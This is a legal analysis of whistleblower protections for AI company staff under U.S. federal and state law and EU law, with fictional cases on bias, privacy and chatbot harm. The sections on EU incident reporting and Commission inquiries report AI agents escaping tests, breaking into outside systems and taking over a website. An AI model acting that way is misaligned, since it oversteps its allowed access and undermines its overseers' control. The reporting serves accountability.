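In practice, the employee's protection against dismissal therefore comes mainly from state law. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 both protect employees who report a suspected violation of a federal statute to a government agency. An employee who helped the same investigation in a state without such a law would have much less protection.

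### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect reports about two subjects (U.S. Senate, 2025).

An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. The technology's capabilities must roughly match or exceed the state of the art. An employee could report weak protection of model weights before anyone stole them. A leak of users' conversations would not qualify, because it would expose personal data rather than the technology.

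An "AI violation" is either of two things:

- a breach of any federal statute or regulation that has to do with building, deploying or using AI, or that happens in the course of that work;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The employee needs only to reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these definitions. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as good faith, but good faith is a lower standard than reasonable belief.

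The bill has no threshold for computing power, revenue or deaths. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, and binds almost any business that pays them. A hospital nurse who reports a dangerous diagnostic model could qualify, as could a freelance red-teamer. The definition of an "artificial system" excludes common products with embedded AI, such as word processors. This exception probably matters little, since the bill's separate definition of AI also includes techniques such as machine learning.

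The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would only partly protect independent evaluators. Gitau and colleagues observe that a researcher at an outside testing organization is neither employed by nor under contract with the developer whose model they test. The bill would bar the testing organization from firing the researcher for a protected report, because the reported violation need not be the employer's own. But the developer could still cut off the researcher's access without violating the bill.

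The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues who the employee reasonably believes can address the problem. It does not protect disclosure to the press. Gitau et al. want it to cover press disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

### The problem of an "appropriate" response

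Federal courts have for years applied the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in cases about government employees. Judges consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court accepted that the chief of the US Park Police had disclosed such a danger when she told a newspaper that understaffing was making a parkway less safe. The phrase can therefore cover the risk of ordinary traffic accidents, which are far less serious than the harms in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

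The bill complicates this standard by protecting reports of a *failure to respond appropriately* to a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, say this wording has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that it could make employees prove two things and would let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

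The reasonable-belief test weakens the objection, since the employee would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But the wording could still exclude the first warning of a danger, which is the most useful one. An engineer who discovers a new danger and tells a manager the same day may have no reason to believe that the company has failed to respond, because nobody there knew about it before. Deleting those words, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would solve the problem.

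### Remedies, waivers and a hidden deadline

An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could sue in federal court, with a jury, if the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days. The burdens of proof come from the aviation statute and are substantially the same as California's. An employee who won would get the job back with full seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs.

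Gitau and colleagues describe the time limit as six years from the retaliation or three years from discovering the relevant facts, whichever is later, up to ten years. That limit applies only to the lawsuit. The employee must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and for that step the bill adopts the procedures of the aviation statute, which allow 90 days. Unless Congress writes a longer period into the bill, an employee who waits four months to file the complaint could lose the claim long before the six years are over.

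Under the federal bill, no contract could waive these rights, and no company could force an employee into arbitration before seeking relief. SB 53 permits arbitration agreements. But the federal bill does not expressly forbid companies to write silencing agreements or threaten to use them, and a worker who doesn't know that a clause is unenforceable may obey it. Gitau and colleagues therefore recommend a ban modeled on Rule 21F-17. They also ask Congress to mention equity in the bill, because double back pay may not replace it, and to forbid retaliation through a worker's immigration status.

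### Bias, privacy and consumer harm under the bill

The bill would protect reports on all three subjects when the employee reasonably suspects a violation of federal law. A fairness researcher could report hiring discrimination under Title VII, and a privacy engineer could report that a company collected young children's data in breach of the federal children's privacy law. The bill would also close the gap in the FTC's own statute by protecting an employee who tells the FTC that a company deceived its users.

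States have written most of the new rules on AI, and the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute. Gitau and colleagues point out that reporting a breach of California's or New York's AI safety law would not in itself qualify a researcher for protection under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. They recommend extending the bill to cover violations of state laws that relate to AI.

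When the conduct breaks no law, the bill would protect a report only if it concerns a danger to health, safety or national security. A report about a chatbot that encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves could qualify, and the bill sets no minimum number of victims. Reports about an unfair but lawful scoring system, or a lawful use of personal data that users find intrusive, usually would not qualify. The bill would therefore improve protection for reports of consumer danger far more than for reports of bias or privacy harm that breaks no law.

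### Where the federal bills stand

The Senate referred Grassley's bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day he introduced it. The bill was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to improve it. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

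In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added protection for contractors, but the original bill already covered independent contractors. By mid-October the House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate text was still the version from its Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The amendment will become law only if the final bill includes it.

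Another proposal, a discussion draft from June 2026, is weaker. Section 113 of the Office of Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) copies most of Grassley's remedies but defines an AI violation only as a violation of federal law, omitting the danger rule and the category of security vulnerabilities. It does add disclosures protected under the statute for federal employees, which include reports of substantial and specific danger. A court might read this addition as restoring the danger rule for private workers or as protecting only government staff. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* mentions only violations of "federal AI law", which is narrower than the draft's wording.

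The same draft would impose a three-year suspension of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A company could argue that the suspension covers SB 53, including its whistleblower clause. General laws would remain in force, so whistleblowers could still use California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740.

Congress has since turned to other bills. Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on transparency and independent evaluation, on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised version and two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Passing any of them would therefore leave SB 53's whistleblower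 clause in place.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

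## EU rules on whistleblowers and serious incidents

The European Union (EU) has one whistleblower law that covers many subjects, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, whereas Congress has written a separate statute for each subject. Since August 2, 2026, the Directive has also covered reports that a company broke the EU's AI Act. The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which include a single death and some breaches of fundamental-rights law. It therefore covers harms that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out.

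### The Whistleblower Directive

An EU directive binds companies only through the national laws it requires member states to pass. The European Parliament's *Protection of persons reporting on breaches of Union law*, an official summary, says the whistleblower directive sets "common minimum standards", which any state may exceed. States had until December 17, 2021 to comply, with two more years for one part of the rules, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2019/1937* (2019). Several were late, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay.

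The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers only certain fields of EU law, though eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, describes them as broad. It lists public procurement, financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food safety, public health, consumer protection, and privacy, personal data and network security. It also covers fraud against the EU's budget and breaches of its competition and corporate tax rules. For staff at AI companies, the most useful fields are product safety, consumer protection and personal data.

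A report must concern a breach, which the Directive defines more broadly than California's section 1102.5 does. The definition includes acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules without clearly breaking them. If a company split a training run between two subsidiaries so that neither reached a legal threshold, an employee who reported it could be protected even if each subsidiary had complied with the wording of the law. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it falls within the listed fields. A breach that has not happened yet also counts if it is very likely.

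The Directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. It covers workers of every kind, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees, as well as the staff of contractors and suppliers. Former workers are also covered, as are applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. Protection extends to anyone who helps a whistleblower make a report, and to colleagues or relatives whom an employer might punish at work because of it. The contracted red-teamers whom SB 53 excludes would normally qualify.

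Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of that acknowledgment, tell the person who made it what they have done about it. Employees may go straight to a public authority, whereas New York's section 740 usually requires them to try the company first. Authorities have the same deadlines, but can take up to six months to reply in justified cases.

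The Directive sometimes protects disclosure to the press or the public, which neither SB 53 nor the general laws of California and New York clearly do. An employee may go public if an authority has received a report and has not taken appropriate action in time. An employee may also go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that the breach may present an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority is unlikely to deal with it effectively. For example, an engineer who learned that a regulator was colluding with the company could go directly to a newspaper.

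The EU burden of proof also favors employees more than California's does. A worker who sues must prove only that they made a protected report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must show that it had justified grounds for its action. Under California's rule, the worker must first produce evidence that the report contributed to the harm.

No contract can waive these rights, not even an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute. Revealing a trade secret is lawful if the person had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to expose the breach. OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have stopped an employee with these rights from making a protected report to an authority or, where the conditions were met, to the public.

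### Reports about the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). As a regulation, it binds companies directly, without any national law.

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU Whistleblower Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. The article took effect on August 2, 2026. Before then, a worker could claim protection for a report about an AI product only if the report also concerned one of the Directive's own fields, such as personal data.

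The AI Act has no equivalent of SB 53's threshold for what an employee may report. A guide on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity. Employees can also report harms to individuals. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned companies from selling systems made to generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban extends to systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. An employee who knows that an image generator's filters are ineffective can therefore report a breach of the Act without having to estimate possible deaths. Employees can likewise report a chatbot that exploits children's vulnerabilities in a way likely to cause them significant harm, which the Act has forbidden since February 2025.

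The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, launched its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. Whistleblowers may write in any official EU language and attach documents in any relevant format. They can answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether the case is within its powers. It tells the whistleblower what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases (eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

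Reports may concern the developers of general-purpose models or the AI systems that the office supervises directly. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, distinguishes this channel from a separate complaint form, which any person or organization can use under Article 85 of the Act. Those complaints are not anonymous, so an employee who uses that form by mistake loses anonymity, the main practical safeguard. A report through the whistleblower channel counts as a report to an authority under the Directive, and someone who reports anonymously keeps the legal protection if the employer later identifies them.

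### Where the protection stops

The Directive does not protect an employee who reports harmful conduct knowing that it neither breaks a law nor defeats a law's purpose. In this respect it is narrower than New York's section 740, which protects some reports of dangerous but lawful conduct. The difference matters less in the EU than it would in the United States because the EU regulates much more of what AI companies do.

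The Directive's list of covered laws omits the EU's laws against discrimination by race, sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. A fairness researcher who reports that a hiring model rejects women can often still be protected, because the model probably processes applicants' personal data. Data-protection law is on the list, and it requires that processing to be fair. If the report also concerns a breach of the AI Act, Article 87 of that Act applies.

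The discrimination laws contain their own protections. In *Hakelbracht* (2019), a shop manager in Belgium told her employer that it could not lawfully reject an applicant for being pregnant, and later lost her job. Belgian law protected only people who had given formal evidence for the applicant. The Court of Justice held that this was too narrow, and that EU law on sex discrimination also protects employees who support the victim informally. A researcher who objects to bias in the company's own hiring is in much the same position as the manager. It is less clear that the ruling helps when a different company uses the model to hire, since the researcher's employer is not the one choosing the applicants.

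National laws differ a good deal. France protects reports of "a threat or harm to the general interest", which can include legal conduct. Germany adds criminal offenses and some lesser offenses to the EU's list but has no general category like France's. A researcher at a Paris laboratory who warned of a lawful but dangerous product would therefore have better protection than one in Berlin. According to the guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states have also often restricted the last-resort option in their versions of the Directive.

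Some national whistleblower laws list each EU statute they cover. If a state has not added the AI Act to its list, an employer might also argue that reports about the Act are unprotected. Article 87 of the Act is a strong answer because it is part of a regulation, which takes effect without national legislation. However, the first employee to rely on it might have to litigate the point.

### Serious incidents involving high-risk systems

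Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- serious harm to property or the environment.

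DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has criticized many of the terms as vague, but the EU definition still differs clearly from the American ones. One death is enough, the model doesn't have to escape anyone's control, and its link to the harm can be indirect. The part on fundamental rights requires neither physical harm nor a minimum number of victims.

Some bias is reportable under this definition. Suppose a hiring system scores applicants of one race lower and an employer rejects them as a result. EU law forbids racial discrimination in hiring, and the ban protects a fundamental right, so the system's fault has led to an infringement. Bias that the developer found and fixed before anyone used the scores would not be reportable, because it led to no infringement. The definition also excludes unfairness that no EU law forbids, such as scoring applicants lower for having a certain hobby,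 unless the hobby is a proxy for a protected trait.

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, normally the companies that developed them, to report serious incidents involving those systems. Annex III lists many of these systems by purpose, including tools that filter job applications, assess creditworthiness, decide admission to schools or price life and health insurance. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because many people use it.

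The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider may file an incomplete report first and must then investigate immediately. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident. The limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. A biased hiring tool sold across Europe could meet that description, so its provider might have to report discrimination within two days, sooner than it would have to report a death.

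Reports normally go to the authority that supervises the market in the country where the incident occurred. When a report involves a breach of fundamental rights, that authority must inform the national bodies responsible for those rights, such as an equality commission. Under a 2026 amendment, a company that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system based on it reports to the AI Office instead. This applies to many systems built by frontier developers.

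### The delay to the high-risk rules

The amendment was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law therefore postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

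Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the delay does not extend to the chapter containing Articles 73 and 87, so both have applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed. Article 73 therefore probably has nothing to apply to until December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk before then. A regulator could answer that a tool for filtering job applications already plainly fits the list of high-risk uses, but a company that disagreed would have the stronger argument.

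The delay also reduces what an employee can report. The high-risk rules will require developers to examine their training data for bias, but a developer that fails to do so doesn't yet break them. An employee in the EU who reports this failure today has to rely on data-protection law, on a ban already in force, or on the argument that a breach is very likely once the rules apply.

The omnibus did help fairness researchers by declaring that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest, and by letting developers of other AI systems and models use sensitive personal data for this work when strictly necessary. Companies therefore have less reason to refuse a bias test on privacy-law grounds. However, the provision only permits this use of data, so a company that never runs a bias test does not violate it.

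### Serious incidents involving general-purpose models

Frontier developers already have a separate duty under Article 55 to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The article applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which presumptively include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state acts. The duty has existed since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Commission has published a reporting form and states that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

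Article 55 does not set reporting deadlines in days. The deadlines are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. The two sets of deadlines compare as follows, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

| Event | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Models with systemic risk, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
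| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code requires a company to update its report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and to file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. A company that has not signed must still meet the duty in Article 55, but must persuade the Commission in some other way that its reports are prompt enough.

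Because Article 55 uses the same definition of a serious incident, some bias may be reportable now, before the high-risk rules begin. If a recruiter asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants and it ranks them by race, the model has arguably led, at least indirectly, to unlawful discrimination. The developer might reply that the recruiter made the decision, or that it did not know about the case. Developers rarely see what their customers do with an answer, so an employee who notices the pattern in internal tests or user complaints may be the only person able to connect the model's behavior to the discrimination.

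The reports made so far concern agents that got out of control, not bias. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed a report about OpenAI agents that had taken over a dormant website for two months in the spring. The Commission would not say when OpenAI filed the report, although promptness is the central requirement of Article 55. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a required report about models that escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. An employee could reveal that kind of omission.

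The definition may also miss serious warning signs. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable in Europe but that future incidents may not be. Article 3(49) requires a harmful result, as does most of SB 53's definition. If a model breaks out of its test environment but is caught before it damages anything, the incident may fall outside both definitions.

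### The 72-hour notice for personal data

A leak of users' conversations comes under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 33 requires the company in charge of the data to notify the national data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible. The company may skip the notice only if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. The GDPR applies to an American company that offers its service to people in the EU.

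Under EU rules, a company would normally have to report that a bug had exposed intimate chats to other users, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require. The duty applies whether a hacker or a careless engineer caused the leak, and whether or not anyone was injured. Because the Whistleblower Directive covers personal data, an employee in the EU who reveals that the company hid the leak has a straightforward claim to protection without relying on Article 87.

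The AI omnibus did not change the 72-hour rule. A separate proposal that the Commission published alongside it in November 2025 would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notice to the authority only when the risk is high.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

Officials told reporters in late July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission about their agents' break-ins before making them public (Foo, 2026). In October, the Commission sent the two companies formal requests for information after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the main legal question is whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

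On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

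The companies' best defense is Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The agents were taking part in internal tests, so several lawyers think the Act does not apply. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market, and that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing.

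The Commission takes a much wider view and told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The Act offers some support for this, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen long before release. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also ends once a model is on the market, so it would not cover a test of a model that customers were already using.

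Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but this is a weaker reply to the companies than it seems. Although the agents reached real companies' systems, an accidental escape is hard to describe as such testing. The Act defines it as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data on whether the system complies.

Read literally, the exemption probably protects a test of a model the company has never released. The Commission's position is stronger if it focuses on how the company assessed the risks of models it sells. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That approach would avoid treating the test itself as the offense.

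The Directive protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that their report falls within its scope. As long as the Commission maintains that the Act covers a model's whole lifecycle, an employee in the EU who reports a model's undisclosed escape has such grounds, even if a court later accepts the exemption.

### What an employee in California can use

The AI Act applies to an American company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model, but the Directive does not automatically protect the company's staff. According to the guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Directive protects people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. An engineer who lives and works in San Francisco under a contract with an American company does not normally meet that condition. If the company fires the engineer for writing to the AI Office, a California court will apply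 American law.

Some people connected with Californian companies qualify for EU whistleblower protection. Staff of a subsidiary in Dublin or Paris can rely on Irish or French law, and they usually keep that protection during a temporary posting to California, because European courts look to the country where a person habitually works. A remote employee who lives in Spain has a good claim to protection even if the employer is American. Google DeepMind's staff in London do not qualify, because the United Kingdom has left the EU and has its own whistleblower law.

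American law does little to protect everyone else. The general whistleblower laws of California and New York cover violations of American law, so an employee who reports only a breach of the AI Act has no clear protection, no matter who receives the report. New York's separate rule on reports of danger might still help.

The employee is better protected if the same conduct also violates an American law. For example, a hiring model that discriminates in Europe may also do so in California. A commitment from the EU's Code of Practice may also become a legal duty in California if a large developer writes it into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. Any employee could then report a breach of that commitment under section 1102.5.

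The Code says that one sign of a healthy safety culture is that a company does not retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks, and it does not limit this to workers in Europe. A company that signed the Code and then fired a Californian whistleblower would face questions from EU regulators, but the employee could not sue under the Code.

An employee in California can still send an anonymous report through the AI Office's channel, and the office can act on it because its powers extend to the company. The employee's main protection is then anonymity. Sending documents increases the risk, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover disclosures to EU officials. Someone who wants to send internal test results to the office should show them to a lawyer first.

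## Three test cases: bias, privacy and consumer safety

Ruth, Tom and Dana are fictional employees of a fictional large frontier developer, a privately held company in San Francisco with customers across the United States and Europe. None of them has any responsibility for catastrophic risk. Each finds a problem, reports it to a manager in writing, gets no reply, writes to a state agency, and loses their job a month later.

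- Ruth tests a tool that ranks job applicants for other employers. It ranks Black applicants below white applicants with the same qualifications.
- Tom prepares training data. The company is training its models on users' private chats, although its privacy policy promises not to.
- Dana studies how teenagers use the company's chatbot. Long conversations with it worsen suicidal thinking in a small share of them.

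Most whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, so each case begins with the laws that the company may have broken.

### A hiring tool that ranks applicants lower by race

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act forbids employers with five or more employees to discriminate by race, and an employer can violate it without intending to. A selection method that disproportionately screens out one racial group is unlawful unless the employer can show a business need for it. Regulations in force since October 2025 expressly apply these rules to automated hiring systems.

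The company might reply that it only sells the tool and that its customers decide whom to hire. The California Supreme Court weakened that defense in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), which involved a firm that gave job applicants medical screenings for employers. The court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can itself be liable under the act if it has at least five employees.

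Ruth may not need this argument, because the text of section 1102.5 does not require the employer to be the one breaking the law. In *Cardenas v. Fanaian* (2015), a California court of appeal held that the section protected a dental worker who told the police she suspected a colleague of stealing her ring. Ruth may therefore be protected if she reasonably believes that the customers are discriminating.

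New York's Human Rights Law also forbids racial discrimination in hiring, but a colleague in New York would have to tie the violation more closely to the company, because section 740 covers only the employer's own practices. New York City separately requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. Section 740, as the New York State Senate publishes it, counts local ordinances as law, so the colleague could report that the company was hiring with its own tool and had skipped the audit. The city's rule does not limit how large a gap between groups an audit may find.

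The Fair Employment and Housing Act and the federal Title VII each ban retaliation against people who oppose discrimination, which gives Ruth two further claims. Title VII also covers unintended discrimination. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so it is still reasonable to believe that the tool violates Title VII.

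Ruth's position is weaker if she finds the bias before any employer has used the tool, because no applicant has yet missed out on a job because of its rankings. But section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, as the California Labor Commissioner's Office confirms in its model workplace notice, *Whistleblowers Are Protected*. Ruth therefore has a stronger claim if she refuses to approve the launch than if she only writes a memo about the test results.

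Rejected applicants, such as one whom Ruth's tool ranks 400th, are unlikely to discover the bias themselves. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (first published in the *UCLA Law Review* in 2019), Katyal (2026) argues for whistleblower protection as a check on biased algorithms, partly because companies keep them secret. One of her examples is a complaint that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. A lawyer for the women who complained pointed out that users do not know what they are not seeing.

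California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, would not help Ruth, because it concerns decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. But two of its provisions could matter to other whistleblowers. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the act bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under it. It also forbids employers to use an automated system to predict that a worker will exercise legal rights and then punish the worker for it. A company could violate that rule if it scanned staff messages to guess who was about to contact a regulator and then dismissed them.

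### Private chats in the training data

A company can usually break its own internal policy without breaking the law, but breaking a published privacy policy can be illegal. An online service violates the California Online Privacy Protection Act if it fails to follow its posted policy, either knowingly and willfully or negligently and materially. The California Consumer Privacy Act also limits the use of personal information to purposes compatible with those the business disclosed when it collected the data. The state's unfair competition law lets public prosecutors sue over a business practice that violates almost any other statute.

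The FTC has treated similar conduct as deception. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app, over allegations that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models it had built with the photos. New York has no comprehensive privacy statute, but section 349 of its General Business Law bans deceptive business practices. A false promise about private chats fits that ban well.

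Tom therefore has the clearest claim of the three under section 1102.5, and a New York colleague would have a good one under section 740. But if Tom copies a thousand intimate chats as evidence, he exposes the same users a second time and gives the company a separate reason to dismiss him. A description of the data pipeline, with dates and file names, would be nearly as useful to an investigator.

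The California Consumer Privacy Act bans retaliation against workers who exercise their own privacy rights, such as by asking to see the data the company holds about them. The ban does not cover employees who report the misuse of customers' data. In February 2026 Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo introduced AB 2021, sponsored by the state's privacy regulator, which would ban retaliation against privacy whistleblowers and pay awards for useful reports (CalPrivacy, 2026). According to Mondaq's *CalPrivacy Supports Bill Providing First of Its Kind Incentives and Protections*, the bill would also protect contractors and agents, and only whistleblowers with a private lawyer could receive an award. For an employee like Tom, the awards would be the larger change, since section 1102.5 already protects his report.

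Federal law gives Tom little protection while his employer is privately held. The FTC's statute doesn't prohibit retaliation, and the securities statutes would help only if the company had also misled investors.

The company also has no clear duty to tell anyone about the training. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require a report, and data-breach laws generally concern outsiders who obtain data, but here the company misused data it already held. The GDPR's 72-hour notice requirement applies to breaches of security, and a deliberate decision to train on chats may not count as a breach. The training may still be unlawful under the GDPR, and a colleague in Dublin who reported it would have a straightforward claim to protection. But regulators might never learn of the training unless an employee reports it.

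### A chatbot that worsens suicidal thinking

Dana's case is the hardest, because a chatbot can hurt people while its operator complies with the rules. Since January 2026, SB 243 has barred operators from running a companion chatbot without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. The law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, not by how the company markets it. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

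The company may satisfy SB 243 by having a written protocol and a chatbot that displays a hotline number whenever a user mentions suicide, even if the rest of the conversation deepens the teenager's despair. Dana would have a better claim under section 1102.5 if she had found that the hotline notice often failed to appear, or that the company was telling parents the chatbot was safe for teenagers when its own data suggested otherwise.

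State prosecutors have brought cases on the second theory. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states may lose, but an employee needs only a reasonable belief, and it is hard to call a belief unreasonable when nine states have alleged much the same thing in court.

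A violation will be easier to identify from July 1, 2027, when most of Adam's Law (SB 1119) begins to apply. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators that let children use their chatbots to assess the risks of each new or substantially modified chatbot and take reasonable measures against the risks they find. They must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from encouraging suicidal thinking, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult. A company that received Dana's findings and released its next version without addressing them would struggle to show that it had met these duties.

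Adam's Law has no whistleblower clause, but any employee who reports a violation of it can rely on section 1102.5. Operators must assess severe psychological harm to a child, even if no other law forbids it. They must also assess discrimination and intrusions on privacy, but only where another law already protects the child. The statute therefore turns some lawful but harmful conduct into a violation that employees can report, mainly in cases like Dana's.

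On January 1, 2027, the law removes SB 243's special rules for users the operator knows are minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. Most of the replacements do not start until six months later. The suicide protocol, which covers users of all ages, remains in force throughout.

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to maintain a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. Dana's colleague there would not need to show a violation, because section 740 also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health. The usual duty to tell a supervisor first would probably not apply, because the conduct could endanger minors.

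California's general law has no such rule for users. The Labor Commissioner's notice lists unsafe working conditions among the subjects an employee may report, but that means dangers to staff. A content moderator who became ill from reading the chats could use that category, but it does not cover harm to the teenagers, because they are not at work.

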